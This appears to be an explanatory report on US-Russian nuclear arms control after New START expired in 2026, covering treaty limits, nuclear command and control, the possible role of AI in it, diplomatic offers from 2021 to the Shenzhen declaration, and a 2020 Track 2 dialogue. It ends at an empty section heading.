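# Proposals for US-Russian nuclear arms control and their relevance to AI in nuclear command

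## What did New START limit, and what is nuclear command and control?

Nuclear arms control means states agreeing to restrict the number, type or handling of their nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have the longest record of it and the most weapons to restrict. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the two countries hold almost 86 per cent of all nuclear warheads. Their last arms control treaty, the 2010 New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), entered into force in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It capped both sides' long-range nuclear forces and gave them seven years, until February 2018, to meet the caps. No agreement has replaced it, and the two countries are without a treaty cap on these weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Officials and independent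 experts have been proposing what should follow. A newer question, besides the older ones about missiles and warheads, is what happens if artificial intelligence (AI) enters the systems that warn leaders of a nuclear attack and carry their orders.

### The three ceilings

New START dealt with strategic nuclear weapons, which travel on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) or heavy bombers. Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, as the formal title begins, set three ceilings for each side:

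- 1,550 warheads, counting those on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed heavy bomber;
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile. New START could count the actual warheads on missiles because each sits in its own re-entry vehicle, the casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that negotiators chose this rule because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count.

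The ceiling of 800 guarded against "breakout", a sudden expansion past the limits. A state with 700 loaded launchers and several hundred empty ones could move stored missiles into the empty ones and soon have a much larger force. Under New START, a state at the limit of 700 could keep only 100 spares. Each side chose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers within the ceilings. Both announced that they had met the limits by February 2018.

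### What the treaty left out

New START did not cover non-strategic nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges. It also did not cover strategic warheads in storage, so once a crew removed a warhead from a deployed missile, the treaty neither limited nor tracked it. Non-deployed missiles were monitored, but the treaty did not limit their number.

New START also put almost no limits on missile defence. Its preamble acknowledged a relationship between offensive and defensive arms, which matters to Moscow because Russian leaders have long believed that American defences could one day weaken their ability to retaliate. The only firm rule, in Article V, barred each side from converting launchers for long-range missiles into launchers for defensive interceptors, or the reverse, and the United States had no plans to do either.

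New START allowed modernisation, and a new model of ICBM or SLBM counted like the old ones. A new *kind* of strategic weapon, one that was neither a ballistic missile nor a heavy bomber, did not count automatically. Article V gave the other side only the right to raise it in a joint commission. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia tested in October 2025, is such a weapon. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hypersonic, but it rides on an ICBM, and New START counted deployed ICBMs. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) is therefore too broad when it lists hypersonic weapons in general among the treaty's gaps.

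The estimates below, from the 2025 version of *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues), give an idea of how much lay outside the ceilings. The page has since been updated for 2026.

| Estimated warheads, 2026 | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, deployed | 1,796 | 1,670 |
| Non-strategic, deployed | 0 | 100 |
| In reserve or storage | 2,604 | 1,930 |
| **Military stockpile** | **4,400** | **3,700** |
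| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | 1,342 |
| **Total** | **5,420** | **5,042** |

Russia's reserve includes about 1,794 non-strategic warheads. The deployed figures exceed 1,550, but they do not show that either country broke the limit, because they include the weapons stored at bomber bases (about 200 in Russia's case), whereas the treaty counted one per aircraft. *Current status*, a separate tally of Russian strategic forces, gives about 1,530 warheads on 575 launchers for January 2026, a total consistent with the treaty's rule for counting bombers. Russia's last official declaration, from September 2022, was 1,549 warheads.

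These numbers are less certain than they look. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads, up to 2,000 of them non-strategic (for shorter-range use). It was the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) then raised their estimate of Russia's non-strategic warheads to fit the American figure, so the agreement between the two does not independently confirm either one. They say they do not have much confidence in the non-strategic estimate.

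### Why rivals accept limits

A state that accepts a ceiling gives up the option of building more in return for the same concession from its rival. The first benefit is predictability. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that New START gave the United States predictability about the future size and structure of Russian forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The cap has now gone, and Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could raise its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent using weapons it already owns. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months and the ICBMs several years. The United States has a similar reserve. Planners who cannot rule out such an increase by the other side will tend to prepare for it, and their preparations then look like the threat the other side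 feared.

Knowing a rival's maximum also lowers costs, because a military does not have to buy weapons for a worst case. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries planned their nuclear modernisation on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. The savings are limited because the treaty capped the number of weapons but not spending, and both countries are replacing nearly every part of their arsenals. The new American ICBM alone is about 81 per cent over its original cost projection.

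Arms control can also reduce the incentive to strike first. If a missile carries three warheads and each enemy silo holds a single missile, an attacker may be able to use one missile to destroy three. When both sides keep multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos, each has a reason to fire before its own are destroyed, a pressure that strategists call "use or lose". Arms controllers use the term "strategic stability" for the opposite condition, in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first or build up its forces, although Washington and Moscow define it differently. START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. New START allowed them but limited the total number of warheads available for a first strike, which is a weaker remedy.

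Some critics also argued in 2010 that Russia would cut its forces with or without a treaty. Even if they were right, the argument that a treaty makes forces more predictable would still hold, because Russia could reverse cuts it had not promised to make. Others said later that New START favored Russia because it did not cover some weapons Russia was developing, and this was a real gap in the treaty.

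### Legally and politically binding agreements

New START was a legally binding treaty. It took effect after the US Senate consented by 71 votes to 26, both houses of the Russian parliament approved the text, and the two governments exchanged the documents of ratification. Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but required it to state those events and give three months' notice.

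A politically binding commitment is a public promise with no legal force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov made one on 12 February 2026, when he said that Russia would respect New START's limits as long as the United States did. A government can make such a promise without a parliamentary vote and within days of a crisis, but it can drop the promise just as quickly, without giving notice or a reason.

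The difference lies more in procedure and political consequences than in enforcement. No court or police force could have compelled either country to keep New START, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while the treaty was still in force. States also do not always act on the positions they declare. The Soviet Union stated that an American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, would be grounds for leaving the first START treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002, but Russia stayed in START.

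### From sensor to launch crew

Limits on the number of weapons do not determine how quickly a state can fire them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Whether and when states launch these weapons depends on nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry out or withhold nuclear orders.

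American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the equipment, facilities, people and procedures used to exercise that authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. American NC3 consists of an estimated 250 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3.

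The American sequence is better documented, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes it in detail. If Russia launched ICBMs at the United States, they would take roughly half an hour to arrive. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Software on the ground would process the signals, and the results would go to Strategic Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian organisation for aerospace warning.

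Duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then give their commanders an initial report on how confident they are that an attack is under way. They also consider other intelligence and whether the country is already in a crisis. Ground radars may detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they were launched. The United States wants evidence from both heat sensors and radars because they work on different physical principles, so a fault or natural effect that produces a false reading in one is unlikely to do so in the other. Computers do much of the work of combining the two sets of data into a single warning picture.

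The president may learn of an attack before radar detects it. Officers add increasingly senior officials to a conference call, although in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president immediately. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. That estimate applies to a launch ordered before the incoming warheads land. The president may also wait until they land, and in a slower crisis leaders may have days or weeks.

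Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Advisers may be out of reach, and the president may ignore them. A military aide always stays nearby with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. Planners can draw up a small new strike fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to design a large one. The president proves his identity to the command centre with a code from a personal card. The centre then encrypts the order as a message of about 150 characters, which it could transmit within a minute.

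Launch crews check the codes in the message against codes from a locked safe. On a submarine, a launch reportedly requires four officers, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. For land-based missiles, five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50 through a voting system. They enter the number of the strike plan, and launch computers assign the targets. Software thus helps process sensor data near the start of the sequence and prepare the missiles near the end, while people judge the warning, choose the response and authenticate the order.

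Much less is public about the Russian side. Kristensen and colleagues report that specialists believe only three people have briefcases for authorising nuclear use: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. An order from President Vladimir Putin would need the signature of one of the other two. Russia can launch its silo and submarine missiles within minutes, and its published 2024 policy lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as one of the conditions for nuclear use. A convincing false warning could therefore be dangerous in Moscow as well as in Washington.

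### Automation, AI and the human in the loop

Most of the computing in that sequence is rule-based automation, an older technique in which a program follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a signal passes a set threshold. Engineers can read the rules and work out what the program will do in a given case, though a large program may still surprise them. In machine learning, developers supply examples and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. An image classifier can learn to pick out a missile launcher in a satellite photograph without anyone writing down what a launcher looks like. Engineers have to learn how the classifier behaves largely by testing it, and the tests may not cover the situation that matters.

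Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response, such as a summary of intelligence reports. Developers also use them to build agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Here, AI means machine learning, including language models, and automation means older software. Either can be part of a decision-support system, which sorts information, makes predictions or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person.

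It is uncertain how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI and machine learning are used in developing and operating many NC3 systems. They report an assumption that the main uses are in support, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. They may differ partly over whether maintenance software counts as part of the system, and secrecy prevents outsiders from settling the rest. Shanahan does consider it almost certain that AI will enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons networks, whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers.

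The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out the three phrases governments usually use to describe the human role. A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot act without a person's authorisation. A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself unless the person supervising it stops it. A human is *out* of the loop when the system selects and acts without any person's involvement. A missile force that fired only on an authenticated presidential order would have a human in the loop. If it fired automatically on warning unless an officer cancelled the launch within two minutes, the officer would be only on the loop, regardless of rank.

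Phrases such as "in the loop" come from debates about weapons that select targets, and they describe human control at the moment of launch better than in the minutes before it. A president who alone can authorise a strike is in the loop even if a machine-learning system has filtered the satellite data and a language model has drafted the briefing. Nuclear-armed states have made various promises about human control, but they have not agreed on definitions or limits for the use of AI tools at those earlier stages.

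## What have Washington and Moscow offered since 2021?

Since the beginning of 2021, Washington and Moscow have made one binding agreement about their nuclear forces, an extension of New START completed two weeks after Joe Biden became president. Neither has since accepted the other's main offer. Moscow declined talks without preconditions in January 2024, and Washington let a Russian proposal to keep the old limits lapse in February 2026. The latest result is a November 2026 promise of dialogue, with no starting date.

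### The extension and the Strategic Stability Dialogue, 2021–2022

New START originally ran to 5 February 2021 and could be extended by up to five years. In 2020 the first Trump administration set conditions for an extension, at one stage asking for a freeze on all warheads. Biden dropped the conditions, and Defense Daily described his offer as a five-year extension with no strings attached, which Moscow quickly accepted. The governments exchanged notes in Moscow on 26 January and the extension entered into force on 3 February, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021). The treaty allowed no further extension, so keeping its limits after it expired in 2026 would have required a new agreement or an informal promise.

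Both governments described the extension as a start. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called it "only the beginning", as the Arms Control Association reported, and said Washington would use the five years to pursue arms control covering all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including non-strategic ones. He also wanted to reduce the dangers from China's growing arsenal. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, Moscow welcomed the predictability that the extension guaranteed but blamed "destructive" American policies for the loss of earlier treaties. It thought the two countries would have to take significant steps before their dialogue was stable again.

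Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and agreed to open a Strategic Stability Dialogue. Its purpose, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021), was to "lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction". The officials who met therefore had no mandate to conclude a treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2021) gave 28 July as the date for the first round.

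Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said before the summit that he wanted to discuss nuclear arms issues, including what might follow New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*. Moscow wanted a wider agenda that included missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. In September the delegations set up two working groups. One was to discuss the principles and objectives of future arms control, and the other "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to cover the topics each side wanted to raise.

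The two governments met three times in the Strategic Stability Dialogue. By the third meeting, in January 2022, Russia had massed troops near Ukraine, and its demand that NATO stop expanding took up much of the discussion. In the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), issued the same month, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom said they intended to keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation and prevent an arms race. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement. Washington then broke off the dialogue, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts, and the two governments have not resumed it.

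### The suspension and the offer without preconditions, 2023–2024

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), a report by the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, he argued that the two countries had signed their arms reduction treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. He also accused the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. The Biden administration called the decision irresponsible and considered it legally invalid because New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension.

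Russia stopped sending data about its forces and refused inspections, which had been paused since the start of the pandemic. Its foreign ministry said Russia would still stay within the treaty's numerical limits until February 2026. The United States later responded by withholding its own data and notifications. From then on, the limits remained in place without the agreed means of verification. In 2025, Putin proposed extending this arrangement.

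Sullivan made the next American offer on 2 June 2023, in a speech to the Arms Control Association. He said the United States was willing to discuss nuclear risks and a framework to follow New START without preconditions, and would not wait for the two countries to settle their other disputes. This meant Russia could have started talks while its war in Ukraine went on. Sullivan also said the United States would keep to New START's central limits as long as Russia did.

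Moscow asked for details, and Washington then sent a written proposal. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov made Russia's refusal public on 18 January 2024. He said he saw no basis for discussing strategic stability with the United States while Western governments were arming Ukraine and waging what he called a hybrid war against Russia. He did not rule out future talks.

By 2023, Washington and Moscow had switched positions on whether to link nuclear talks to the war in Ukraine. Washington had ended a nuclear dialogue over the war in 2022 but now wanted to keep the two separate, while Moscow insisted on linking them. Moscow probably had a reason besides resentment: Western governments were withholding some weapons from Ukraine for fear of escalation, and talks that eased this fear might have made them less cautious. If this was Moscow's reasoning, better terms on missiles and warheads would not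 have changed its answer.

### Putin's offer to keep the limits, September 2025

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries respect New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. The offer depended on the United States doing the same and taking no steps that, in Moscow's view, upset the balance between them. It was meant to preserve stability and leave time to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Putin did not attach the condition about Ukraine that Lavrov had insisted on twenty months earlier. He also did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges, so each side would have had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence.

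Without verification measures, compliance with some of the pledge's limits would have been easier to check than with others. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile in its silo carries. A year of restraint would still have had some practical value, because it would have postponed the quickest increases, on bombers and submarines. It would mostly have delayed the start of the slower work on ICBMs.

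President Donald Trump told reporters in October 2025 that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed. On 7 January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that it would be appropriate for China to join a new agreement, but that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, supported a temporary arrangement when she testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 February. According to the Arms Control Association, she argued that without one the United States might have to respond to China's nuclear build-up while Russia was rapidly loading more warheads onto its missiles.

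### The expiry of New START, February 2026

Trump responded on 5 February, the day the treaty ended, writing on social media that American nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending New START. He did not specify in the post what such a treaty would limit or who would sign it. He also did not directly address the Russian offer of a year of informal restraint, which would not have extended the treaty itself.

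According to a media report, American and Russian negotiators had discussed a gentleman's agreement the same day, on the margins of other talks in Abu Dhabi, under which neither side would add warheads to its missiles for the time being. Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, said on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, "I know of no such agreement." He added that the matter was still in the president's hands. It is unclear from his statement whether the negotiators reached an understanding that Trump had not approved or only talked about one.

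Separate statements by the two governments came close to the same result. Lavrov made a conditional promise of restraint, which the Arms Control Association dates to 11 February in this account and 12 February in another. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, had indicated that the United States would expand its forces only if the president directed it to. This left the decision to the president without promising restraint.

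DiNanno was more specific about Washington's longer-term aims. He told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that a new agreement had to account for all Russian nuclear weapons, including the novel systems, and address the rapid growth of China's stockpile. He did not explain where such talks could take place or what Moscow and Beijing would gain from them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also wanted China to take part. On 17 February Yeaw named another format, multilateral strategic stability talks, which he said could also address nuclear-armed states outside the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Within six weeks, American officials had spoken in favour of a deal with Russia alone, a deal that also included China, and a wider multilateral process.

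### American proposals to the nuclear powers, April–October 2026

The Trump administration has made proposals to Moscow, but their content remains largely secret. Yeaw told the NPT's review conference in New York on 29 April that the United States had given "detailed proposals to Russia and China, and among the P5" earlier in the year. The P5 are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The proposals covered possible initial steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. But *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing.

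In arms control, "transparency" usually means that states tell each other more about their forces, and "risk reduction" refers to measures such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. Such steps can prevent misunderstandings, but they do not limit weapons. If Yeaw's description is accurate, the United States offered Russia a way to begin talks but not a replacement for New START's limits. His public description did not mention AI.

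On 1 May France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the five powers discuss how to monitor nuclear test sites and detect explosions of any size. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, bans even very small explosions that produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Washington alleges that China broke this standard with a 10-ton explosion in June 2020 and that Russia has also tested in secret. The test-ban organisation's sensors detected two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged Chinese explosion. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that they were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and that the data alone could not establish the cause.

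The five powers have a channel for such discussions, the P5 process, in which senior officials have met informally and infrequently since 2010. They met again in New York in the week of 5 October, but no government has published what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). On 8 October Yeaw repeated the accusations against China and Russia at a public event and argued that the test-ban treaty's monitoring system could not verify a ban on the smallest tests. Several diplomats found his presentation confrontational. He may have wanted to show why new monitoring was necessary, but the two governments he accused were among those whose consent he needed.

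The nearest thing to a public Russian reply came on 23 June from Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who deals with arms control. He said Moscow had noticed signals from Washington about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, including in talks between the two countries alone. But he said a full dialogue would require certain conditions, among them a change in American policy towards Russia, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

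### The Kremlin's calls for talks, autumn 2026

By September the Kremlin was publicly asking for urgent negotiations. Trump had suggested discussing limits together with China, and Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov responded on 28 September that US-Russian talks should have begun "yesterday". He argued that experts needed to start soon because negotiations would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 1 October Putin told the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign policy forum, that Moscow was ready to begin as early as the next day if Washington showed interest. Life.ru's *Ядерный диалог откладывать нельзя* reports both statements.

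Trump said on 19 October that he was ready to discuss denuclearisation, his usual word for cutting nuclear arsenals, at a possible meeting with Putin and President Xi Jinping in China. Peskov repeated his appeal the next day. He called the absence of a treaty extremely dangerous and said talks with Washington could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays Russian state broadcaster RT.

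On the same day, 20 October, Ryabkov said Moscow did not yet see the preconditions for resuming a bilateral dialogue on strategic stability, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The two statements are compatible if Peskov was describing what Russia wanted and Ryabkov what he expected to happen. But Peskov's appeals committed Russia to nothing and placed responsibility for the delay on Washington. Ryabkov's account is the better guide to Russian policy because his ministry would have to conduct the talks. He was still saying much the same a month later.

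Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, said on 16 November that a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible. RIA Novosti's report, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026), contains no terms for it. Such a treaty would be harder to conclude than one with Russia alone, which Trump had considered acceptable in January.

### The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026

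Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, alongside a summit of Pacific economies, in the first meeting of its kind. Afterwards they released a joint declaration of four points, whose full text appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the limits of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. The fourth, which is two sentences long, concerns nuclear weapons.

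In the first sentence the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985. Biden and Putin repeated it in June 2021, and all five recognised nuclear powers did so in January 2022. Washington ended its dialogue with Moscow within two months of the January 2022 statement. The formula expresses a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war but does not oblige a government to change its forces or plans.

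The second sentence contains the only new commitment, that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. "Will conduct" is firmer than a statement of willingness, but officials can hold a dialogue, unlike a negotiation, without trying to agree on a text. The leaders set no date and did not specify which officials would attend, how often they would meet or what they should try to achieve. "Reducing nuclear risks" could cover hotlines and launch notifications without changing the size of any arsenal, and preventing proliferation mainly concerns countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons.

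The leaders did not mention limits, reductions, verification or New START. In their opening paragraph they committed to maintaining strategic stability, but they did not define the term, on which Washington and Moscow have long disagreed. The five-power statement of 2022 had gone further by including a promise to seek ways to prevent an arms race and the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The new declaration is only politically binding. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would have to comply with it.

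The declaration does not mention AI. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI, but he was describing a conversation with only one of the two leaders and did not connect it with nuclear command. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons does not include Russia. Officials could raise AI in command systems under the declaration's broad reference to nuclear risks, but none of the three governments has announced that it intends to do so.

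The meeting may have moved China slightly. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. One omission is weak evidence that China has dropped the condition, and Ryabkov said the next day that, as he understood it, the Chinese position had not changed. Trump also told Fox News that morning that the Chinese, when asked to stop building, wanted to know whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. That would be more than half of the US military stockpile.

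Little has followed so far. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep in contact at working level. Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* reports that on 20 November Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point but saw no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He thought it too early even to discuss their format. Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reports that about a week after the summit Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, said diplomats would continue the work but the three countries had not yet planned any consultations on nuclear risks. In December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial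 by its director, Daryl Kimball.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still implement several Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risks. They notify each other of certain missile launches and run risk reduction centres around the clock. These channels can help prevent a misunderstanding, but they do not limit how many weapons either country deploys.

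### How each government explains the failure

The two American administrations have given different explanations. Biden's officials blamed Russia, first for the invasion and then for the suspension. Trump's officials have mostly blamed the treaty, which RTVE reports they considered obsolete because it did not include China. DiNanno's list of requirements added the Russian weapons that New START had never counted. These gaps were real, but they better explain why Washington wanted a different treaty than why it declined a year of restraint while negotiating one. Trump also said he would make a deal without China, which weakens the claim that China's absence ruled one out.

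Kimball is harsher, writing in an editorial that Trump let New START expire without any attempt to negotiate a successor. Kimball leads an organisation that campaigns for arms control, and the administration did make proposals after the expiry, as Yeaw described. But Washington has not pointed to any negotiation on a successor before then. Kimball also says little about Russia's refusal in January 2024, which took away two of the years in which the two countries could have negotiated one.

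Moscow presents itself as the side that made an offer and received no answer. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published six months after the expiry, says that Russia proposed to extend the limits and Washington refused to hold a dialogue in present conditions. This fairly describes what happened to Putin's one-year offer, but it leaves out Sullivan's offer. It also does not fit well with Ryabkov's insistence that the United States must first change its policy towards Russia. If that is the condition, American acceptance of the one-year offer would have kept the limits in place but might not have led to the talks it was meant to allow time for.

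Ryabkov has another objection, which predates the war and would apply even if relations improved. He said after Shenzhen that nuclear risks cannot be considered apart from all the other factors that affect strategic stability, a position Russia has held for many years. He considers it reckless to reduce security to the nuclear factor while new military technologies keep appearing. Ryabkov, the Russian official most likely to shape the promised dialogue, therefore already considers its stated subject too narrow. He did not name AI among the new technologies, so his remark is compatible with discussing AI but is not a Russian proposal to do so.

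## How should new talks be organised, and in what form agreed?

The leaders in Shenzhen promised a dialogue without settling how to divide up its subjects or what kind of agreement it might produce. American and Russian experts had discussed both questions six years earlier in a Track 2 dialogue, in which participants do not represent their governments. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that studies global security, hosted four long conversations in November and December 2020. CSIS published the results in March 2021 as *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control*. The PIR Center's edition, published under the same title (Conley, Orlov and colleagues, 2021), includes a page of highlights and differs in some of its wording.

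The participants arrived at five principles:

- begin talks early;
- signal "buy-in", so that each side can see that the other values the process;
- table, sort and prioritise the issues;
- be ready for agreements, while aiming for treaties and a lasting process;
- respect domestic politics in both countries.

All the participants agreed that cooperation to manage nuclear risks was worthwhile, but they disagreed, even within each national group, about how to pursue it. The report attributes many views to "some participants" or "one participant" without saying how many people held them, so it is better evidence of which ideas were discussed than of a joint position.

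### Early talks and willing partners

Participants from both countries criticised the first Trump administration for waiting until spring 2019 to discuss New START's extension seriously. It then added other requests, such as Chinese participation, until the talks ran into the American election. The participants were frustrated by this and knew the next five years would bring elections too, so they wanted negotiations on a successor to start as soon as the extension was in place.

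Washington and Moscow roughly followed this advice. They opened their Strategic Stability Dialogue less than six months after the extension, but held only three meetings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine halted the talks.

Long gaps between negotiations were already normal by then. *Beyond New START* (Albertson and Sokov, 2023) contains a separate forecast by each author of what might follow the treaty. Nikolai Sokov, of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, counted roughly five years without negotiations in the 22 years from 1969 to 1991, but only about five years with them in the 31 years after the Cold War.

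The next negotiation will probably take longer than New START's, which lasted less than a year, so a late start could do harm. Michael Albertson, a former American official who worked on the treaty, attributes its speed to conditions that have since disappeared. The negotiators could build on decades of earlier agreements, and many of them had negotiated with each other for years. Few people with that experience are left.

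The call for buy-in had a similar origin. Some participants thought the Trump administration had assumed that Russia needed arms control more than the United States did and would make concessions to get it. They wanted both governments to be more flexible about long-held positions and each to accept that the other had legitimate concerns. George Perkovich, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a similar argument in "No Losers", an essay in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft, 2024). He cites a White House recording from March 1972 in which President Richard Nixon complained that his secretary of state cared only about what Washington could get out of its arms talks with Moscow. Nixon told Henry Kissinger that he wanted to know what the Russians were after, if only so that he could get the better of them.

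Both governments showed willingness to engage after 2021, but at different times. Sullivan offered talks without preconditions in 2023, and Moscow turned him down. Putin offered to keep the limits in 2025, and Washington let the offer lapse. Albertson had described the underlying problem before either offer. When each side believes that the other needs an agreement more, it withholds something both of them value in the hope of a better deal. The result is "an illusion of a negotiation", in which positions harden and neither side proposes a text.

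The participants' advice on domestic politics dealt mainly with Washington. They said an agreement would need support from both parties in Congress, so negotiators should involve members from the start. They also expected the 2024 presidential elections in both countries to make negotiating harder. The American election did matter, because the administration in office during New START's last year wanted a different treaty.

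A few decisions by the leadership in Moscow mattered far more than the election. In November 2022, Russia cancelled a meeting of New START's joint commission two days before it was due to start. Sokov infers from the style of the first official statements that the decision came from the very top of the Kremlin and surprised Russia's own diplomats. His evidence is indirect, but if he is right, consulting legislators would not have prevented the cancellation.

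In 2020 the Americans disagreed most sharply over how long to extend New START. Some favoured several shorter extensions within the five-year limit. They feared that a full extension would "reward" Moscow, make talks less urgent and move the expiry date beyond Biden's term. Others wanted the full five years because the United States would keep its right to verify Russian forces and negotiators would have time to cover more kinds of weapons. The Russians all favoured five years. Those who wanted shorter extensions were right about the date, since New START expired under a president who did not want to prolong it. But renewing a shorter extension would have required Moscow's consent during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty might have ended sooner.

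### Dividing the agenda

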